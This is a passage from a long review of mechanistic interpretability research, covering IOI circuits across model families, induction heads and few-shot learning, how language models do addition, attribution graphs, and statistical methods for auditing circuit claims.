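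Differences in method may explain why the name mover result for Pythia 1B seems to conflict with the finding that name movers perform much of the final step across the Pythia family. Tigges and colleagues selected heads partly by their causal effect and patched their paths to the output. Xu selected heads by attention alone and ablated them outright, so later components could compensate. Ablating the name movers and S-inhibition heads together reversed Pythia's preference, from a logit difference of 4.00 to −0.47, even though ablating the name movers alone had improved performance. One would expect this if other heads can compensate for the loss of the name movers.

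Xu tested three more tasks and reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same main type of head with a similar effect. One pair comes close to contradicting this, because previous token heads had the largest effect in both OLMo (−32 points) and OLMoE (−38 points) when the models had to recall which of two people lives in which city. The types of head that matter can therefore recur across models, but not reliably enough for researchers to assume they will.

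The paper also states that "GPT-2 124M" can't do IOI, which would contradict the original study if this were the GPT-2 small that OpenAI released. However, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses that name for a new model trained on a different web dataset. If the paper tested that model, the failure isn't evidence about OpenAI's GPT-2 small, though it would show that a model can have the same architecture without acquiring the ability.

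### Shared directions in six language models

Schiffman also searched for cores in GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. For subject–verb agreement, each model had a single direction in its later layers that tracked whether the subject was singular or plural. Reversing a model's position along that direction made the model prefer the wrong verb form. Across prompts, these positions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between the GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. The correlation shows that the models share a variable, but they may compute it differently, since models that choose verbs correctly will tend to agree on this measure however they identify the subject.

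The IOI result goes further because it relates two stages of the task. One core was at the second mention of the repeated name and the other at the last token. Together they had 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model. Keeping only the two cores at those positions preserved the choice of name almost perfectly. Reversing either core switched the name, and removing both brought performance close to chance.

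Schiffman then fitted a linear map from the first core to the second. When fitted and tested on the same model, the map predicted on average 77% of the last token's core's response to swapping the other core. A map fitted on another model predicted 60% after the two models' activations were aligned, and nothing when the alignment was scrambled. In Trott's terms this is relational evidence, since information about the repeated name passes between the same two places in a similar form.

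It doesn't identify which heads carry the information, so the components could still differ greatly. But the two studies used entirely different models. Looking for these cores in Pythia 1B, OLMo and OLMoE would directly test whether their different heads perform a shared function.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Some abilities appear only in large models, so no small circuit exists to compare them with. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied one such ability, answering multiple-choice exam questions by letter, in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Chinchilla got 68% right, while a 7-billion-weight version got 26%, about what guessing would give. The smaller model also failed on artificial questions that required no knowledge, only finding the letter next to a given word.

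The methods used on small models also worked here. Lieberum and colleagues calculated each component's direct effect on the four answer letters, and found that 32 of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 of the 80 MLP layers supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When they copied in the activations of all 45 components from a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer. Some problems known from small models also appeared. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers suspected that backup behaviour was distorting some measurements.

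The most interesting heads attend from the last token to the correct letter and copy it into the prediction. Earlier heads collect information from the text of the correct option and pass it to the copying heads' queries. S-inhibition heads steer name movers in a similar way in GPT-2 small, which has less than 1/500 as many weights. The heads have similar functions and interactions in both models, but this is little evidence about the rest of the circuit. Lieberum and colleagues did not explain what the 13 MLP layers compute, and they only sketched the earlier stages.

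Explaining what the copying heads represent proved harder. Three dimensions of their queries and keys were enough to reproduce their effect on ordinary questions. The researchers guessed that these dimensions encode an option's place in the list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
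| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D | The three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers instead of letters | Chinchilla did poorly, and the copying heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The heads therefore use something like an item's position in a list, combined with information specific to the letters A to D. A circuit diagram based on ordinary exam questions would not have shown this.

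Chinchilla is the largest model in any of these studies, but Lieberum and colleagues didn't compare its circuit with those in other models. The largest model in a comparison across families is Qwen2.5 32B, and that comparison tested directions rather than individual heads. Comparisons of named heads go up to about 7 billion weights, and the test of the IOI algorithm across sizes goes up to 2.8 billion.

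The developers of most current frontier systems don't publish how many weights the systems have, so the difference in size can't be calculated. But Chinchilla dates from 2022, and today's leading systems are far more capable. They also receive extensive further training after learning to predict text, and they often write long passages of reasoning before they answer, while nearly all the measurements here concern the choice of a single next word. To find out whether a frontier system completes an IOI sentence the same way GPT-2 small does, researchers would have to intervene inside it, which outsiders usually can't do because the weights are private.

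## Induction heads and addition, followed from small networks to large models

Researchers have followed two findings from very small networks into models with billions of weights. One is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. The other is addition on a circle, the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a network trained on modular arithmetic.

### The two-head mechanism

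If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A comes up again, an induction head raises the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the weights of a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. It needs one head in each layer:

1. At B, a previous token head in the first layer adds a record to the residual stream that the token before B was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches the key at B, because that key contains the record of A. The head therefore attends to B.
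3. The induction head copies B into the prediction.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't follow it, because it has no earlier layer to write the record.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later parts, with no change to its weights. They measured it as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th.

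Olsson and colleagues couldn't read the mechanism from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they identified induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head has to attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise that token's logit. More than one mechanism fits this definition, and in GPT-2 they saw signs of another, in which an earlier head retrieves the position where the current token first appeared and the induction head attends to the next position.

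### How strong the first evidence was

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the models' new errors were consistent with how these heads work. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at finishing the name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

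Two changes can happen together because of some third change, so the researchers also altered the architecture. They let each head blend the key at token $j$ with the key at the token before:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The blend serves the same function as the previous token head, so an induction head needs only one layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before.

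Ablation gave the most direct evidence. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models, which went up to 13 billion weights, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
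| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for large models comes partly from examples. One induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model also attended to the matching word when the prompt repeated a sentence in another language. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category in a made-up labelling task. These heads could do more than literal copying, but a few examples aren't enough to establish how much of the model's in-context learning depends on them.

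Olsson and colleagues acknowledged the main alternative, that the many additional heads in a large model may begin to combine in other useful ways at the same point in training. They also thought their case was stronger for the moment when induction heads form than for the end of training.

### Induction heads and few-shot learning

Many researchers use "in-context learning" for something narrower, few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives worked examples of a task and then a new case. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether induction heads cause that ability. They compared them with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact code for the task. To score a head as a function-vector head, they:

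1. averaged its output over prompts that demonstrate a task properly, such as giving the opposite of a word;
2. shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task;
3. put the average output into the run on the shuffled prompt and measured how much the right answer's score rose.

Yin and Steinhardt scored attention heads for induction and for function vectors in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights, and took the top 2% of heads of each kind. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. But the two scores were related, and in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating a model's induction heads could therefore also remove heads that work partly as function-vector heads. To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind while sparing the top 2% of the other.

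In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads in this way lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect, so studying that model alone would not have revealed the difference.

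The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose those heads by their causal effect on few-shot tasks, but chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. They tested the heads on new tasks, but a head that helps with 26 few-shot tasks will probably help with others too. This bias doesn't affect the finding that ablating induction heads does no more harm than ablating random heads.

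These results don't directly contradict the original claim, because Olsson and colleagues measured how loss changes along a text. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found the opposite in models above 345 million weights: ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. In their smallest models, ablating either kind did no more damage than ablating random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the strong causal evidence from 2022 for small models with MLP layers. Part of the disagreement may be because Yin and Steinhardt spared the function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads.

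Induction heads may also have helped with few-shot learning earlier in training. In the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many function-vector heads first behaved as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction makes the function-vector mechanism easier to learn, and suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

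Induction heads remain essential on some tasks in larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to learn the structure of synthetic token sequences from the prompt. When every induction head was zeroed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted at chance level, and a 3-billion-weight model did only somewhat better. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

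### A mechanism that depends on the training data

Even a two-layer transformer doesn't always learn an induction head. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained such networks on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of $K$ tables, each giving the probabilities that one symbol follows another. A network can predict the next symbol with an induction head, which here counts what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. Or it can recognise which table produced the sequence and use the probabilities it has memorised for that table.

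The second method uses a different circuit. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, and the last MLP layer makes a prediction from the average and the current symbol. Gibson and colleagues copied the average from a sequence made with one table into a run on a sequence made with another. The network then predicted according to the table behind the copied average, so the last layer evidently uses the average to determine which table to apply.

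| Number of tables | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | To recognise the table, without ever forming an induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | An induction head first, then recognition if training continues |
| Above about 7,000 | An induction head, which remains |

The upper limit is an extrapolation from how long the induction head lasts at smaller values of $K$. The lower limit seems to depend on which circuit develops first. Slowing the learning of previous-token attention roughly doubled the lower limit, while speeding up memorisation by telling the network which table was in use raised it about tenfold. With 94 tables, some of 64 networks that differed only in seed soon formed an induction head, while others still had none after 50,000 training steps.

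The recognition circuit resembles function-vector heads in that copying one vector changes which task the network performs. In the middle range, it also develops after the induction head, as function-vector heads do in Pythia. The resemblance may end there, because the recognition circuit works only for tables the network has memorised, while a language model can often follow examples of a task it has rarely seen.

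The best-supported part of the 2022 claim is that induction heads form in both small and large models and help them continue patterns from earlier in the text. The evidence from larger models doesn't support extending the claim to few-shot learning. Researchers also have not shown that induction heads account for most of the fall in loss from earlier to later tokens in a text in large models.

### Addition as a collection of heuristics

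Induction heads are easy to recognise in a large model because they have a distinctive attention pattern. Addition is harder to trace because a language model learns it from text along with everything else.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models of 6 to 70 billion weights on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Activation patching pointed to a circuit in which a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, the circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96. About 200 neurons in each of those MLP layers (1.5%) were enough to produce the right answers.

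The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many neurons followed a simple pattern, which they called a heuristic. One neuron, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. No single heuristic gives the answer, but several together can. In an invented example, one neuron raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 130 to 165, and a third those ending in 8. The only number whose logit all three raise is 158.

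Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic procedure to match 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. When they ablated all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other prompts. They also ablated neurons chosen for each prompt from the heuristics that applied to it, which lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number from unrelated heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer chosen this way brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint they tested, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

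These ablations are good evidence that the neurons matter for the prompts their labels suggest, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that the models have no algorithm. A neuron that is active when the result is between 150 and 180 must receive an input that already depends on both numbers. Its label describes when the neuron is active but not how the model combined the numbers.

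The account also only partly explains the models' mistakes. Prompts that the models answered wrongly had more matching heuristics on average, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected fewer. The heuristic neurons did give the right answer slightly less total support on those prompts.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion weights, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They approximated the residual stream at the number $a$ with a straight line and four circles:

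$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Here $C$ is a fitted matrix. Numbers with the same last digit share a point on the circle with period 10, and the circle with period 2 has one point for even numbers and one for odd. A line and a circle together make a helix. All four periods divide 100, so in this description only the line separates a sum of 23 from a sum of 123.

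To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum whose first number was not $a$ and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's value for $a$. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the answer that would be right if the first number were $a$, in the layer where each replacement worked best.

| Replacement | $a + b$ | $a - 23$ | $a \times 1.5$ | Solve $x - a = 0$ |
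|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 | 6.70 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 | 4.34 |
| The nine main directions of variation | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 | 4.77 |
| Polynomial in $a$ | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect of the real activation. It does worse on the other two tasks, which suggests that the models also represent something else about numbers. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the fit isn't flexible enough to work as a lookup table.

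Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a + b$, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. When the researchers replaced those neurons' inputs with values calculated from periodic functions of $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

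They call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate its defining step, which multiplies sines and cosines of the two numbers. Finding a helix for $a + b$ doesn't prove that the models use the clock, because a pizza network also produces waves in $a + b$. They accept that the clock may be one of several methods the models use. The $a + b$ helix had less causal influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

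The helix and the heuristics may describe much the same neurons. A neuron that favours results ending in 8 has an activation that repeats every ten numbers as $a + b$ grows, and a neuron that favours a range of results could follow a wave with a long period. The counts in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) fit this reading. Among the Llama-3-8B addition neurons labelled in the paper, the most common types were patterns in the result's digits (808 neurons), its remainder after division (596) and its range (387), though a neuron can have several labels. If so, the remaining disagreement is about whether the steps that produce those waves amount to an algorithm.

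### Attribution graphs and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic looked at addition in a commercial model, using attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on an 18-layer language model, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph describes one prompt at a time, and making one takes three steps:

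1. Train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers using features that are inactive on most text. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 30 million features.
2. Build a local replacement model for the prompt. The transcoder takes the place of the MLP layers, attention patterns stay as they were in the original run, and error terms supply whatever the features fail to reproduce.
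3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, then remove the features and connections that contribute little.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. The error terms make the outputs match on that prompt, but they are an unexplained part of the computation. A replacement can also match a model's outputs through a different computation, as the compressed sorting network did.

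For that reason, the researchers check a graph by intervening on the original model, suppressing some features or injecting others. One of their graphs, for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, has features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". If the graph is right, replacing the Texas features with features for California should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is an interchange intervention on a variable from the graph, and it can show that a graph is wrong about the original model.

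Lindsey and colleagues describe two parallel paths for addition. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, if the rough path puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the exact path gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95. The rough path resembles the range heuristics in Llama3-8B, and the exact path serves the same function as a circle with period 10. This agreement is encouraging because the methods and models are so different, but it concerns what the parts represent more than how the model computes them.

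The method gives satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts, according to Seven Mental's notes on the paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. That figure is based on the researchers' own judgement of their graphs. Even the successful graphs are incomplete, because the methods capture only a fraction of the model's total computation, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge and rakaar points out in *Paper of the Day*. The published cases are good evidence that such mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can't show what is typical of the model.

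### The same sum in symbols, words and code

All of these studies used arithmetic written in symbols. Naganna and colleagues asked whether the same neurons also handle sums written as Python code or word problems. In three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, they ranked neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, they looked only at MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards, at the last token.

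With the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer in each format, keeping these shared neurons and mean-ablating the others in those layers preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction. Ablating only the shared neurons severely damaged performance, while ablating random neurons had little effect.

The researchers also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures for symbolic addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% for multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

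In Llama-3-8B, a probe could read the right answer from the residual stream more than half the time by layer 19. The patches covered layers well beyond that, so many of the copied activations may already have contained the finished answer. The random control can't rule this out, because random neurons wouldn't carry the answer. So the experiment shows only that the last stage works in the same form across formats. The earlier stages could still differ, and Naganna and colleagues cite a study in which the attention connections that bring numbers to the last token in plain arithmetic failed on word problems and code.

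The neurons' roles were also only partly stable. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same set of heuristic labels in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. The labels overlapped far more than chance would predict, so a neuron's role usually changed only in part.

Research on small networks gave useful leads in both cases. Induction heads carried over to large models as a recognisable mechanism, though later researchers revised the account of which abilities depend on them. Of the algorithm for addition, only the circles carried over. Someone using the modular network to predict how GPT-J adds would have been right to look for waves, but would not have expected periods tied to decimal notation or a straight line representing size. They still couldn't confirm that GPT-J multiplies the waves together.

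## What evidence each kind of claim needs

Replacing GPT-J's activation for a number with a helix changes its answer to a sum nearly as much as replacing it with a real activation. That supports a claim about an effect, but the claim that GPT-J runs the clock algorithm needs more. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, their paper on causality in interpretability, sort such claims with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions. Applied to a name mover in GPT-2 small, it looks like this:

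| Rung | Question | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the head's output differ between sentences that call for "Mary" and sentences that call for "John"? | Records activations |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the head's output change the logit difference, on average? | Ablates or patches over a sample of prompts |
| Counterfactual | On this one sentence, where the model wrongly chose "John", would a different output from the head have produced "Mary"? | Compares both cases on that sentence and states what else stays fixed |

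Evidence from one rung of Pearl's ladder of causation doesn't support a claim on the next rung up. Ablation and patching are interventions, which belong on the middle rung. If ablating a head lowers the average logit difference by 1.0, the drop may have been 1.0 on every prompt, or 2.0 on half of them and zero on the rest, so you can't tell from the average whether the head mattered on a particular prompt.

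Joshi and colleagues consider a researcher who patches a set of components, sees the behaviour change and calls the set *the* mechanism. Calling it *the* mechanism implies that the model needs this set to produce the behaviour and that no other set could produce it. They place necessity on the third rung of Pearl's causal ladder and treat uniqueness as a separate requirement. As a practical step, they endorse patching in both directions (denoising and noising).

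Counterfactual claims, the third rung, are easier to test in networks than in patients. A doctor can't give a person a drug and withhold it at the same time, but a researcher can run a network on the same sentence with a head intact and with it ablated. Deciding what to hold fixed is still hard, because an ablation that lets later heads compensate can give a different result from one that freezes them. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching a transformer amounts to a true counterfactual.

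Evidence from the right rung can still fit several explanations, as with the thousands of interpretations of a single XOR network. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims with the methods behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, often because of a word such as "encodes" or the definite article in "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues assigned claims to rungs largely by the usual meaning of the verbs, but specialists may use those verbs loosely without misleading one another. The figure therefore measures how researchers write more than how often they are wrong, and the study doesn't treat it as a sign that the findings are unreliable.

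### A checklist for circuit claims

Careful wording doesn't help a reader decide whether a circuit claim is true. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for a shared system for checking such claims after publication. They start from the conflicting published accounts of the card-shuffling networks. They want a public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and small corrections, and turn the lessons into guidelines.

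One of their examples is a comment on an online post about the IOI circuit. The comment reports that a researcher retested the circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, though the commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone who reads only the original paper would not see this result.

Lan and colleagues say their aim is to argue for the system rather than lay down specific rules, but they include a trial checklist for claims about minimal circuits. A language model reads a written account of a circuit and marks whether it contains clear evidence on ten points:

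1. The account claims that the circuit is minimal or sparse.
2. The circuit is sufficient for the behaviour.
3. The circuit is necessary for it.
4. The circuit is in fact small.
5. The result holds on new data.
6. The examples are not cherry-picked.
7. Interventions support the causal claim.
8. The method gives a worse result on a null baseline, such as a network with random weights.
9. The result is stable across training seeds.
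10. Where the search had to break ties, the researchers tried the alternatives.

A sample account of an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit passed the first eight checks but failed the last two, which concern seeds and tie-breaking rules. These failures matter because seeds and tie-breaking rules have each changed which circuits researchers found.

The eight passes are less reassuring because the checklist records whether an account offers each kind of evidence, not how strong that evidence is. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit would get credit for sufficiency and minimality, although it failed Shi and colleagues' statistical tests of both. The checklist also has no item on whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

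Their procedure for auditing a patching study goes further by requiring the auditor to rerun part of the study. The auditor collects the model, prompts, code and seeds, confirms that the corrupted prompts change the model's behaviour, reproduces some of the patches, and repeats them with other metrics, corruptions and prompts. In their invented example, a model spots possible heart attacks in short descriptions of symptoms, and the study scores each patch by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors recompute the results as logit differences, several components that seemed important turn out to have no effect or a negative one.

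A patch can raise the probability of one label without changing the model's preference between that label and another. Suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.20, "non-urgent" 0.40 and everything else 0.40, and a patch changes these to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but "non-urgent" is still twice as likely, so the logit difference between them hasn't changed.

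### One witness, or every smaller set

An auditor who asks for evidence of sufficiency also has to decide how much evidence is enough. He et al. treat this as a measurement problem. No number of tests can settle a claim if the results would be the same whether it was true or false.

Two networks demonstrate this. One has four noisy units that each take input from the other three, and the other is a chain in which each unit after the first noisily copies the one before it. Two steps after the input, both networks give each output with the same probability, so tests of input and output at that delay can never distinguish them. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials.

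For IOI, He and colleagues define $\mu_S$ as how often patching a set of heads $S$ switches the model's answer. The patch replaces the heads' last-token outputs with their outputs on a sentence that differs only in the repeated name. A set is sufficient if $\mu_S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The table gives the best success rates, the size of the smallest sufficient set, and the median number of interventions needed to certify that this size is enough at $\tau = 0.9$.

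| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at $\tau = 0.9$ | Size at $\tau = 0.95$ | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
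| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 656 |

GPT-2 small needs three heads at the 0.9 threshold, and the five seed models need two. The seed alone doesn't explain this gap, because the seed models also had different training data and scale their attention scores differently. The seed does explain why circuit size differs among the five at $\tau = 0.95$, but there small differences in success rate put the models on either side of the cutoff. In the model with seed 21, the best pair's success rate went from 0.958 to 0.937 and then to 0.963 over the second half of training. Its circuit size therefore went from two to three and back to two, while its accuracy stayed at 98.5% or more. Reporting success rates along with circuit size keeps such a change from looking like a new mechanism.

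To show that some set of three heads suffices, a researcher needs to find only one set of three that meets the threshold, by any method. Showing that no smaller set suffices takes more work, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set, any one of which could meet the threshold. For GPT-2 small, that means ruling out 144 single heads and 10,296 pairs.

The number of tests for a witness depends on how far its success rate lies above the threshold. A certificate is a rule for stopping and asserting the claim that errs with probability at most $\alpha$. He and colleagues prove that any certificate sure to assert a true claim needs on average at least

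$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mu_S\ln\frac{\mu_S}{\tau} + (1-\mu_S)\ln\frac{1-\mu_S}{1-\tau}}$$

interventions. With $\tau = 0.9$ and an error of 5%, a set with a success rate of 0.975 needs at least 69 and a set with 0.905 at least 21,000 or so. Close to the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost. This is why the same claim, that two heads suffice, took 391 interventions for one seed model and 72,728 for another.

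The certificate gives each candidate set a score that starts at 1, rises when a swap succeeds and falls when it fails. If the set's true success rate is at or below the threshold, the score doesn't rise on average. Like a gambler's stake in a game with no expected profit, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A researcher who waits for a score of 20 before asserting that the set is above the threshold therefore has at most a 5% chance of asserting it wrongly, even if they check the score after every test.

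With many candidates, the certificate averages their scores. If only one of 106 candidates is good, its score has to reach about 2,120 to bring the average to 20. The score grows exponentially, so this takes only about two and a half times as many tests as reaching 20. Multiplying the scores instead would require evidence about every candidate, which took 5 to 143 times as many interventions in these models.

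Researchers more often score all the candidates on one batch of prompts and report any set whose score exceeds the threshold. He et al. tested this method on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It led them to wrongly support the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. At a success rate near 0.9, the typical sampling error on 100 prompts is three points, six times the half-point margin, and picking the best of many candidates favours those that scored well by chance. When they used the certificate, they asserted none of the false claims in 3,600 audits of the same models.

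### Registering a claim before testing it

He and colleagues then tested the method on seven instruction-tuned models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, with three tasks: IOI, recalling a country's capital, and multiple choice. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, they followed the same steps:

1. Search for small sets of heads that change the answer.
2. Estimate each set's success rate on new pairs of prompts.
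3. Write down the claims, the candidate sets and the predicted number of interventions.
4. Test the claims on freshly drawn pairs until the certificate stops or the budget runs out.
5. Check each certified set on a further independent sample.

The search can't bias the result, because only interventions made after a set has been proposed count as evidence for it.

The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions each. The three failures all involved a 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the leading sets succeeded between 98.04% and 98.10% of the time. Every certified set exceeded its threshold on the final sample. The number of interventions fell within the range registered in advance for 89% of the certified claims, compared with the intended 80%.

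The 220 claims are not independent discoveries, because each combination of model and task supplied up to 14 overlapping claims about seven thresholds. The researchers also registered only claims that the earlier estimates supported by at least 0.2 percentage points. The success rate shows that the procedure can confirm true claims with a predictable amount of effort, but not how many published circuit claims are true.

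Each smaller set took only a few interventions to rule out, but there were many sets. A set that succeeds at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures in a row are enough to dismiss a set. One model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs, and ruling them all out took about 112,600 interventions. The error rate stays at 5% however many pairs there are, because the only possible error is dismissing a set that suffices.

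All 118 claims of this kind passed, but He and colleagues could determine the exact size at the 0.9 threshold in only six of the 16 combinations. In Qwen2.5 3B, IOI takes between three and six heads, and showing that three are not enough would mean ruling out nearly 32 million sets. The exact sizes also vary within one model family. Recalling capitals takes two heads in the model with 1.5 billion weights and three in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion.

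These certificates remove most of the doubt about sampling, but the three heads suffice only in the sense tested by the last-token swap. All three are S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, so copying their outputs redirects the name movers, while the rest of the model still has to do the rest of the task.

### What the parity networks establish

The 30 six-unit parity networks from He and colleagues are small enough to test every case instead of a sample, so they are useful for seeing what evidence each of the four kinds of claim still lacks. In each test, the network reads three bits, the researcher replaces the values of some hidden units with the values those units have after three other bits, and the network then reads the last three bits.

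Suppose that after the network has processed 110, we replace the values of some units with the values they have after 100, then feed in the remaining bits, 011. The original string, 110011, has four ones, so the correct output is "even". If the replaced units carry the parity of the first three bits, the network should now output "odd", as it would for 100011.

The effect claims need no further evidence within the range tested, because the researchers tried all 64 subsets of units on all 512 combinations of bits. Each success rate applies only to swaps after the third bit of a six-bit string, so longer strings or swaps at a different point would need their own tests. Replacing nothing already succeeds about 50% of the time, because the two beginnings have the same parity in half of the combinations. A set with a 90% success rate could therefore still fail in a fifth of the cases where the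 answer should change.

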